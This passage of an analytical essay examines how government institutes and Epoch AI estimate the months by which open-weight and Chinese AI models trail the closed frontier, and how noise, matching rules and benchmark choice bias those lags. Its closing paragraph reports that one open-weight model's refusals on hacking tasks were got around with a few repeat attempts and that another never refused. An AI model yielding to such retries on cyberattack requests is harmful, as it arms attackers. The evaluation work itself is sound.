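The choice of benchmarks probably matters more than either. Treating six of CAISI's benchmarks as a sample of all those it might have used gave GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro a standard error of 23%. Applied directly to the lag, that is 2 months, for a 95% interval of about ±4 months. This may be too pessimistic, because a different set of benchmarks would also change the measured speed of the frontier. The lag in months might barely change if V4 Pro looked further behind on tests where American models had improved quickly, but it would grow if V4 Pro looked further behind because the tests covered something DeepSeek had neglected. Finding out how much of the error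 cancels would require refitting all the models, including GPT-5, with different benchmarks.

CAISI also compares whole trend lines, and says the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly 8 months. This uses many more models than a comparison of V4 Pro with GPT-5, so luck in a single score matters less. But the lag is constant only if the two lines are parallel. If the Chinese line is steeper, the lag shrinks every month, and an average over the whole chart overstates the current lag.

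### Matching the follower to a past leader

A tester can estimate the lag without a slope by finding when a leading model reached the follower's current score. CAISI's comparison of V4 Pro with GPT-5 is the simplest form of this method. UK AISI does the same for hacking skills by naming the closed model that an open-weight model resembles.

A match with an older model's score indicates the lag only if the older model was at the frontier when it came out. V4 Pro's 800 on CAISI's scale is also statistically indistinguishable from the 749 of GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released five weeks earlier. That doesn't mean V4 Pro was five weeks behind the frontier, because GPT-5.4 mini was a cheap model well below it.

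For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI finds the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the best open-weight model. The lag is the time since that date, averaged over those days. A follower has plausibly caught up with an older leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of the bootstrap refits of the index. This rule gives the 4-month lag. The 6-month lag comes from requiring the follower's central estimate to be higher than the leader's.

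### Why noisier data give a shorter lag

Suppose the difference between two models varies across refits in a bell curve with standard error SE_d. The follower wins at least 5% of the refits as long as it trails by no more than 1.645 × SE_d. The 5% rule therefore gives the follower a head start of that many points before the matching begins. On a steady trend, the lag becomes:

L = (G − 1.645 × SE_d) / b

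The head start grows with the noise. The table shows the result for a gap of 8 points when scores rise by 14 points a year. The last column applies the opposite rule, which counts the follower as caught up only if it wins at least 95% of the refits.

| Standard error of the difference | 5% rule, months | Higher central estimate, months | 95% rule, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
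| 1 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 12.5 |

With a standard error of about 5 points, the 5% rule would show no lag. A tester could get this result just by using fewer benchmarks, even if the followers had made no progress.

The standard error of a paired difference in Epoch AI's May data seems to be about 2.3 points, which gives a head start of 3.7 points and a lag of 3.7 months, close to the published 4. The 4-month figure is thus near the lower end of a 90% interval for the lag on a given day, and the 6-month figure is closer to its centre. Epoch AI's word "plausibly" is accurate, but a reader who sees "4 months" in a headline will take it as the best estimate.

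The head start also explains why Epoch AI's 8-point gap doesn't match its 4-month lag. Together they imply that the frontier rises by 24 points a year, but the measured rate is 14. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate had the same mismatch, at about 7 points and 3 months. The lag seems to have grown by a month between the two estimates, but they cover different periods, and part of the change could come from a change in the precision of the scores. The 5% rule can't separate that effect from a real increase in the lag.

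The rule can also favour a badly measured model over a well measured one. In the May data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a lower central score than Kimi K2 Thinking (144.9 against 145.6), but the upper end of its 90% interval is higher (159.4 against 152.1). Under the 5% rule, Qwen3-Max would probably match a later leader and so have a shorter lag than Kimi K2 Thinking. Qwen3-Max isn't open-weight, so it didn't affect this estimate.

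Using the central estimates avoids this, because noise then raises the lag about as often as it lowers it. The 5% rule is reasonable if the aim is to avoid calling a model behind without good evidence. It tends to underestimate the lag, which is the cautious error for someone deciding how long a dangerous capability will stay out of the public's reach. Epoch AI notes that both methods may underestimate the lag because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. A plausible reason is that their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones.

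### A fixed tolerance

Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, which found an average lag of 7 months, used no bootstrap. It counted two models as equal if they scored within one point of each other, which also shortens the measured lag, by about 0.9 months when scores rise 14 points a year and 2 months at the older rate of 6 points a year. But this tolerance is fixed, so it doesn't grow when the data are noisier.

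The tolerance is arbitrary, and the lag can be sensitive to it. In this comparison, Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8. With a tolerance of 1.5 points instead of 1, the Chinese model would have counted as level with o3, and the current lag would have been two to three months shorter.

### The frontier is a staircase

Small changes in a follower's score have such large effects on its estimated lag because the frontier rises in jumps. The 13 reasoning models in Epoch AI's data set their records 16 to 104 days apart, and the jumps ranged from 0.3 points (GPT-5 Pro over GPT-5) to 6 points (o1 over o1-mini). The follower's score matches one of these records, and a slightly higher score can move the match to the next record and shorten the lag by the whole time between the two releases.

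GPT-4 is the most extreme case. In Epoch AI's September data it scores 126.2, and it held the record from March 2023 until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus passed it with 126.5. GPT-4 Turbo followed in April 2024 with 127.6. A follower released in mid-May 2024 would be 14 months behind if it scored 126.1, just below GPT-4, but only five weeks behind if it scored 126.6, between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Half a point changes the lag by 13 months, and the 90% interval on GPT-4's score is 9 points wide.

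This also explains the longest lag in Epoch AI's American–Chinese comparison, the 14 months between GPT-4's release and May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. Chinese models improved during that time, but the lag grew by a day each day until one of them surpassed GPT-4.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026. The next table shows the May data under the rule of the higher central estimate.

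| Best open-weight model | Period | ECI | First closed model above it | Lag at the start and end of the period, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 to 26 January | 146.5 | o3 (April 2025) | 8.5 to 9.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January to 6 April | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 to 8.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 to 19 April | 149.9 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8.0 to 8.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April to 28 May | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 to 6.3 |

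The lag dropped by more than three months overnight twice and rose gradually the rest of the time. It averaged about 7 months over the whole period. Epoch AI reports 6, so its method must differ from this reconstruction in some detail, such as the date it assigns to a model.

In the May version of the index, GLM-5.1 scored 1.7 points higher than Kimi K2.5, but its release did not change the lag. Its score of 149.94 was still just below GPT-5's, which is fixed at 150.00. In the September version, GLM-5.1 scores 150.85, ahead of both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, so the next model above it is Gemini 3 Pro. This revision of less than one point, well inside the error bars, cut GLM-5.1's lag on its release day from 8.0 months to 4.6.

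The estimated lag also depends on which days are measured. Epoch AI averages over all days, including the weeks in which the followers release nothing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures only on days when an open-weight model sets a new record among open-weight models, using a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Only 23 of the 324 models on the company's list qualify. The lag is normally at its lowest on these days, so this method tends to give shorter lags than a daily average. In the table above, the three release-day lags within the period average 6.2 months, compared with 7 for all days.

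Matching also tends to give a shorter lag than a trend line through the same models. Between releases, the staircase is below the line and reaches a given score later. On average, the difference is about half the time between records, or 0.9 months for Epoch AI's 13 models.

The next table compares the rules on V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (ECI 157.3), using the September data. The two bootstrap rules are approximations that assume the score errors are independent and bell-shaped.

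| Rule | V4 Pro (24 April 2026), months | Kimi K3 (16 July 2026), months |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| First leader with a score at least as high | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Scores within one point count as equal | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Follower wins at least 5% of refits | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Follower wins at least 95% of refits | 12.3 | 7.1 |

The 5% and 95% rules together give a 90% interval of roughly 5 to 12 months for V4 Pro and 3 to 7 months for Kimi K3. For V4 Pro, this is about twice as wide as the trend line's interval of 7.6 to 10.9 months, because the frontier rises in steps. V4 Pro is 0.8 points below GPT-5, which came after one step and before a long stretch in which the frontier barely moved. With a tolerance of one point, V4 Pro matches GPT-5 but still falls 0.05 points short of GPT-5 Pro. If it had matched GPT-5 Pro too, its lag under that tolerance would be 5.2 months instead of 6.5.

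The trend line is less jumpy because it replaces the staircase with an average. Its narrower interval is right only if the reader wants to know about the smooth trend. A reader who wants to know when a model this capable was first available, for example to judge how much time defenders had to prepare, needs the staircase and its wider interval.

### The highest noisy score is too high

All of these rules define the frontier as the highest score so far. Like the best of several runs, that score is too high on average, because models with positive errors are more likely to set the record.

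A small simulation shows how this happens. Suppose developers release one closed model a month, and true capability rises 1.2 points with each release, or about 14 points a year. Each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, close to what Epoch AI's intervals imply for recent leaders. The errors in the table come from pairs of digits of pi, treated as random numbers and converted to follow a bell curve.

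| Month | True capability | Error | Measured score | Measured frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150.0 | −2.1 | 147.9 | 147.9 |
| 2 | 151.2 | −2.0 | 149.2 | 149.2 |
| 3 | 152.4 | +2.9 | 155.3 | 155.3 |
| 4 | 153.6 | +0.8 | 154.4 | 155.3 |
| 5 | 154.8 | −0.7 | 154.1 | 155.3 |
| 6 | 156.0 | +2.5 | 158.5 | 158.5 |
| 7 | 157.2 | +1.6 | 158.8 | 158.8 |
| 8 | 158.4 | −0.9 | 157.5 | 158.8 |

The measured frontier is above the newest model's true capability in six of the eight months, and by 0.7 points on average over the whole period, although the measurement errors average only 0.3. The third model's lucky score keeps the record for three months, while the better models of months 4 and 5 don't count as frontier models.

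Suppose a follower appears in month 8 with a true capability of 154.0 and, for simplicity, no measurement error. The true frontier passed 154 in month 5, so the follower is 3 months behind. The measured frontier passed 154 in month 3, so the measured lag is 5 months.

The example with eight models uses only one random draw of errors. The next table gives the excess averaged over all possible errors, after releases have continued at this pace for a while.

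| Standard deviation of the error | Average excess of the measured frontier | Excess in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.2 points | 0.1 |
| 2 points | 0.8 points | 0.7 |
| 4 points | 2.9 points | 2.4 |

The excess also grows with the number of models near the top. With two releases a month instead of one and an error of 2 points, the excess is 1.4 points, or 1.2 months. The top of Epoch AI's list became crowded in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.5 points of each other, and each has a 90% interval about 6 points wide, so which of them holds the record depends largely on chance.

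The bias is smaller when models share part of their error, as they seem to in the May version of the index, because the shared part can't favour one model over another.

The best follower is also chosen for having the highest of several noisy scores, so its score tends to be too high, which shortens the estimated lag. If there are as many leaders as followers and the tests measure them equally well, the two biases roughly cancel. But if a tester compares one model, chosen in advance, with the best of many rivals, the biases don't cancel and the estimated lag is too long.

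A trend line smooths out individual lucky scores but doesn't remove the bias, because testers usually fit it only to the models that set records. Resampling makes the bias worse if the tester picks new record holders in each refit, because it adds more noise to the scores and so raises their maximum. A better approach is to choose the leading models without looking at their scores, for example by taking each top developer's newest flagship, and fit the trend to all of them. The line then runs through the average flagship instead of the best one, so the tester has to treat the followers the same way.

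## How wide the published lags are

Since October 2025, government institutes and research groups have published lags of 3 to 8 months for the best open-weight or Chinese models. Several of these figures come with a range, such as "4 to 7" or "4 to 14", which is easy to mistake for a margin of error. Only one of the six main estimates in the table has a confidence interval in months.

| Estimate | Follower and leader | Tests | Matching rule | Lag in months | Second figure |
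|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models since 2023 | ECI | Average distance in time between the two record lines; gaps that aren't significant count as ties | 3.5 | 90% confidence interval, 1.1 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | ECI | Day by day; scores within one point count as equal | 7 | Lowest and highest day, 4 and 14 |
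| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 16 benchmarks, 35 models | Resemblance to GPT-5 | About 8 | None |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | ECI | Day by day; the follower must not be significantly worse | 4 | 6, under a stricter rule |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and closed models | 70 hacking tasks with 5 attempts each; simulated networks with 10 runs | Resemblance to an older closed model | 4 to 7 | Lowest and highest result |
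| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the American frontier | Most of the May benchmarks, plus ExploitBench | Resemblance to GPT-5.2 | 6 | 4, on hacking tests alone |

CAISI named the models that GLM-5.2 resembled, and the 6 and 4 months follow from their release dates.

Estimates for specific skills are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's work, gives lags of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and 6 to 7 months on hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the follower. 4o4-ai, a site that reposts the newsletter Import AI, describes a study that rated hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about 3.2 hours, and GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months.

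A small benchmark like the furniture test gives only a rough estimate of a lag. The test has 60 photos from three builds, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or about 5 points a month. At that pace, a follower seven months behind the leader would score around 44%. With 60 photos, the 95% margin of error at that score is almost 13 points, or about two and a half months either way. The margin is wider if a single mistake about a build makes a model get most of that build's photos wrong.

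### What the ranges mean

UK AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. On the 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. On the simulated corporate network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was 6.7 months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and a model can stall for lack of either hacking skill or long-term planning.

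The range also leaves out part of the evidence for V4 Pro. On the network test, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was 6.8 months older and was not a leading hacking model when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on that test is therefore at least 7 months, and the published results don't give an upper limit.

Neither end of the range has its own error bar, but a rough one can be calculated. If the models solve about 60% of the short tasks, and repeated attempts agree as often as they did on Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, a score from 70 tasks with 5 attempts each has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. On CAISI's general capability scale, 10 points correspond to one to two months of frontier progress, so a reported lag of 4 months could be as short as 2 or as long as 6. UK AISI also reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, but the hardest level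 has only eight tasks and a margin of about 30 points.

In Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese AI, the range of 4 to 14 months shows how the lag varied over time, rather than a confidence interval for the mean of 7. The 14 comes from the long wait to pass GPT-4 and is no guide to the lag today. A confidence interval for the mean would depend on how many independent stretches the three years contain. If there were about six, and the lag varied by about 3 months between them, the interval would be roughly 4 to 10 months, but that is a guess.

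Another test or another year of data can widen a range but never narrow it, whereas it normally narrows a confidence interval. The chance that a range contains the true lag also depends on the number of results. If the results are independent and each is equally likely to be too high or too low, a range of two results contains the true lag only when they fall on opposite sides of it, which happens half the time. The chance rises to 87.5% with four results and 97% with six.

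Some ranges may reflect uncertainty about which release date to use rather than statistical noise. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold the weights back for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If GLM-5.3 matched the leading models of 5 February, it was 6.2 months behind when it was announced and 6.7 months behind when the weights were due. Rounded to whole months, those figures would give the range "6 to 7".

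The institutes also measure lags from different dates. CAISI and UK AISI count from the release of the older model that the follower performs like. Epoch AI's daily method counts from the day a better model surpassed that older model. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and UK AISI saw a large jump in hacking ability with Mythos Preview in April. A model released in June exactly level with Opus 4.6 would be 4 months behind by UK AISI's method and as little as 2 months behind by Epoch AI's.

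### One model, lags from 2 to 9 months

V4 Pro has more published lags than any other model, which makes it the best case for separating noise from the choice of benchmarks.

| Who measured or compared | Tests | V4 Pro's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's results | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| DeepSeek | General knowledge | 3 to 6 |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 |
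| UK AISI | 32-step simulated attack | 7 or more |
| CAISI | Its own suite | About 8 |
| Matching on the September version of the ECI | Many public benchmarks | 8.5 |

Readers can disagree about the lag shown in a single chart. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, placed V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on UK AISI's short tasks, which implies a lag of 5 to 8.5 months. UK AISI itself gave Opus 4.5 as the comparison and 5 months as the lag.

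The six lags in the table have a standard deviation of about 2.5 months, using the midpoint of DeepSeek's range. Converted to months, the standard error from sampling questions is less than half a month for CAISI and probably nearer one month for UK AISI, which used 70 tasks. Sampling error therefore accounts for somewhere between 2% and 15% of the variance among these lags. The rest comes from which skills the tests cover, how hard the tests are and how the tester matches models.

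CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek lies in three tests that, according to CAISI, DeepSeek's report did not feature: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive. All of V4 Pro's large deficits to Opus 4.6 in CAISI's table are on these three. On the other six tests in the table, V4 Pro is ahead by an average of 0.7 points, so those six alone would suggest that it had caught up with a model less than three months older.

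One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to well-known public tests. Tuning to ARC-AGI-2 or PortBench would be difficult, because ARC-AGI-2's questions are semi-private (a few outside parties may have seen them) and PortBench's are private. But V4 Pro also trails on CTF-Archive, which is public. Another explanation is difficulty, since scores on four of the other six tests were close to the ceiling, leaving little room for a gap. The private tests in this suite are also among the harder ones, so nine benchmarks aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

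CAISI's chart of the dispute makes the contrast look sharper than it is, because both halves show selected benchmarks. One half shows those that DeepSeek chose, and the other shows tests from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. The 8-month figure comes from the whole suite, so it doesn't have this problem.

### Tests that outsiders can't check

One possible criticism of CAISI's figure is that nobody outside CAISI can verify it. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published the tasks, so outsiders cannot check whether the benchmark happens to favor American models. The non-public ARC-AGI-2 questions belong to the ARC Prize Foundation. In May, CAISI promised fuller accounts of PortBench and its capability scale later.

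In the published scores, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 by less when the two non-public benchmarks are excluded. With CAISI's equal weights for each domain, GPT-5.5's lead in the share of correct answers falls by a third, from 20.0 points on all nine benchmarks to 13.4 on the other seven. Opus 4.6's lead falls by about half, from 7.7 points to 4.0. A lag estimated from the public benchmarks alone would probably be shorter than 8 months, but not zero.

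CAISI defends its suite by saying it committed to it in advance. A dated list published before testing would let outsiders confirm this, although a tester can still choose a lopsided suite in good faith. To guard against ordinary mistakes, CAISI also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond before relying on its copy of the model.

The best support for CAISI's 8-month estimate comes from data CAISI didn't collect. Matching V4 Pro on the September version of the ECI gives a lag of 8.5 months, with GPT-5 as the matching leader, the same model CAISI picked. This agreement is partly luck, since other reasonable matching rules on the same data gave lags from about 5 to 12 months. Still, if CAISI's private test suite were biased, its estimate would have been unlikely to come so close to the ECI's.

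### Has the lag changed?

A change between two lags is harder to establish than either lag alone, because the difference includes the errors in both. Three apparent changes have received public attention.

Epoch AI reported a gap of 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026, and called the newer gap "slightly larger". Part of the difference is rounding, since the October estimate was 3.5 months. Its interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months corresponds to a standard error of about 1.3 months. The May estimate has no interval in months, but the error on its gap in points is equivalent to about one month. The half-month increase is only about 0.3 times the combined standard error, so it is not evidence that the gap widened. Epoch AI also warned in October that its estimate was probably too high because it had not yet scored the newest open-weight models.

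CAISI's estimated lag fell from about 8 months for V4 Pro to about 6 for GLM-5.2 (8.5 to 6.1 by exact dates). If the choice of benchmarks gives each lag a relative error of 23%, as it did for GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro, the 2.4-month drop is about one standard error of the difference. That standard error is somewhat smaller if the two assessments share most of their benchmark error, as they should.

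The tests differed slightly, however. CAISI's July results include ExploitBench but no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most points. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable on the seven July tests that allow a comparison, differing by an average of 0.6 points. Yet CAISI matched them with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, two leading models released four months apart. The difference between their lags must come from the hacking tests, from older benchmarks that also feed the capability scale, or from rounding in the match, so I wouldn't read the drop from 8 to 6 as a trend.

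UK AISI's change, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, is the best supported of the three. The two newest lags on short tasks, 4.3 and 5.0 months, are both shorter than any UK AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If nothing had changed, the chance of the two newest lags also being the two shortest would be 1 in 10 with three earlier models and 1 in 21 with five. The narrowing on short tasks is therefore probable, but it is significant at the 5% level only if UK AISI tested at least five earlier models, and it has not published the number.

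The case doesn't hold on the simulated network, because 6.7 months and "7 or more" are both inside the old range. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the 4 to 7 months without this distinction. UK AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

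One such jump can change a lag more than a year of steady catching up would. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos Preview around 7 months ahead of the trend. A follower that matched Mythos Preview in August 2026 would be 4 months behind if measured against the record, but 3 months ahead if measured against the trend line, which would not reach that level until November.

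These errors also limit which future changes in the lag can be detected. If each estimate has a standard error of 1.3 months, like Epoch AI's from October 2025, two independent estimates must differ by more than about 3.5 months for the change to be statistically significant. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If the lag is now 6 months and grows to 9, a single pair of estimates could easily fail to detect the 3-month increase.

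### Which lags exclude zero

A lag of zero would mean that the best follower is level with the best leader today. Ruling that out takes much less evidence than measuring the lag, because the history of the frontier isn't needed, only evidence that the follower trails the current leader.

By this test, most of the main lags are clearly above zero. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 460 points, which is 23 standard errors by CAISI's published intervals and more than 4 if the benchmarks themselves are treated as a sample. GLM-5.2 scored below GPT-5.5 on all nine of CAISI's July tests. Epoch AI's interval for the gap between open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026 is 7 to 11 points.

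Epoch AI's 4-month lag estimate includes a significance test, since the lag on any day is above zero only if the current leader is significantly better.

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate is less clear, because its interval in months excludes zero but its interval for the gap in points runs from 0 to 14. The averages cover a period in which the gap closed for a time. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Llama is American, so this is consistent with Epoch AI's other finding that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States.

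### Nearly closed, or several months behind

The case that the gap has nearly closed rests partly on a private test. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of office work called AA-Briefcase, in which models use thousands of unpublished files to produce documents such as spreadsheets and presentations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's model had a rating of 1543 in July 2026, second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, had 816. Moonshot could not have tuned its model to those files, so the usual explanation for good Chinese results on public tests doesn't apply.

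The 31-point gap to Claude Fable 5 means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 54% of the time. Reliably detecting a preference that small would take around 1,000 direct comparisons. On the company's broader Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 scored 57, comparable to GPT-5.5, which was less than three months older.

Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that Moonshot's next model had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the time taken to match a closed American model at 93 days on Progress Index v1. The percentage gap reported in the press also narrowed, to 3% in October from an average of 10% to 15% for the year before the summer of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.

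Most of these comparisons use a convenient American model, not the best one. Passing GPT-6 Astra does not mean reaching the frontier, and EconoTimes also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index. A lag of exactly 93 days is also more precise than the dates allow. Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November, so the choice of date alone changes the lag by 12 days.

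A persistent lag is easiest to see in hacking. Kimi K3, the model that came second on office work, scored 32.2% in the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The odds of success differ by a factor of almost seven. The 32.2% comes from ExploitBench alone, though Shen calls it an overall score. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, scored well above 32% on CAISI's version of the test, so Kimi K3 was at least about 3 months behind when it came out in July. The data support only this lower bound, which is weaker than The Decoder's claim that the result fits UK AISI's pattern of 4 to 7 months.

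Descriptions of the same model can differ widely. On the day in August that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios ran a headline calling it nearly as good at hacking as American AI. In October, Epoch AI's index put it 6 to 7 months behind. Z.ai had earlier placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench, CAISI measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6, a gap of roughly three standard errors.

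The strongest evidence for a lasting lag is that separate testers with separate questions keep finding one. Using different sets of tasks, CAISI and UK AISI both found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched Opus 4.6's. The human-time study of GLM-5 and Epoch AI's index for GLM-5.3 gave somewhat longer lags in the same field. The results are not fully independent, because the testers compare against the same few closed models and some of their benchmarks overlap. But that shared noise would not keep producing lags of 4 to 7 months if the true lag were zero.

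The published estimates agree on the direction of the lag, but its size is uncertain because known biases push both ways. Poor hosting, which WeirdML has pointed to, and untuned setups make the lag look longer, while lenient matching rules and reliance on public benchmarks make it look shorter.

The two readings also measure different things, and both can be right. If the frontier speeds up, a follower can be fewer months behind even though it is more points behind. Something like this happened in hacking in 2026, when GLM-5.2 was only 4 months behind on short tasks, but April's American models were so much better that the gap in ability was large. A company choosing a model for office work can reasonably act as if the gap had nearly closed, but a government estimating how long it has to prepare for today's best hacking tools cannot. For that estimate, the short end of each range is the cautious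 choice.

### Models outside the data

All of these lags compare models that testers could access. No confidence interval covers the error from leaving out unreleased models, because those models have no scores to resample.

The size of the error depends on how long each side holds its models back. Suppose the leader finishes its models h_L months before release and the follower finishes its own h_F months before release. The lag between the best models that exist is then:

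L(existing) = L(public) + h_L − h_F

If o3's delay of almost four months were typical of leaders and GLM-5.3's two weeks typical of followers, a public lag of 6 months would mean a lag of about 9 months between existing models. Those delays may not be typical, and developers rarely say when they finished a model, so estimates of leaders' delays (h_L) and followers' delays (h_F) are mostly guesses. Chinese developers can hold models back too, which would shorten the lag between existing models.

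For misuse, the models people can use matter more than the models that exist, and this can make the effective lag shorter than the measured one. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. In a separate check on 10 ExploitBench tasks, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused. V4 Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts got around the refusals. For an attacker whom the closed models turn away, the most capable model available may therefore be an open-weight one 4 to 7 months behind the frontier.
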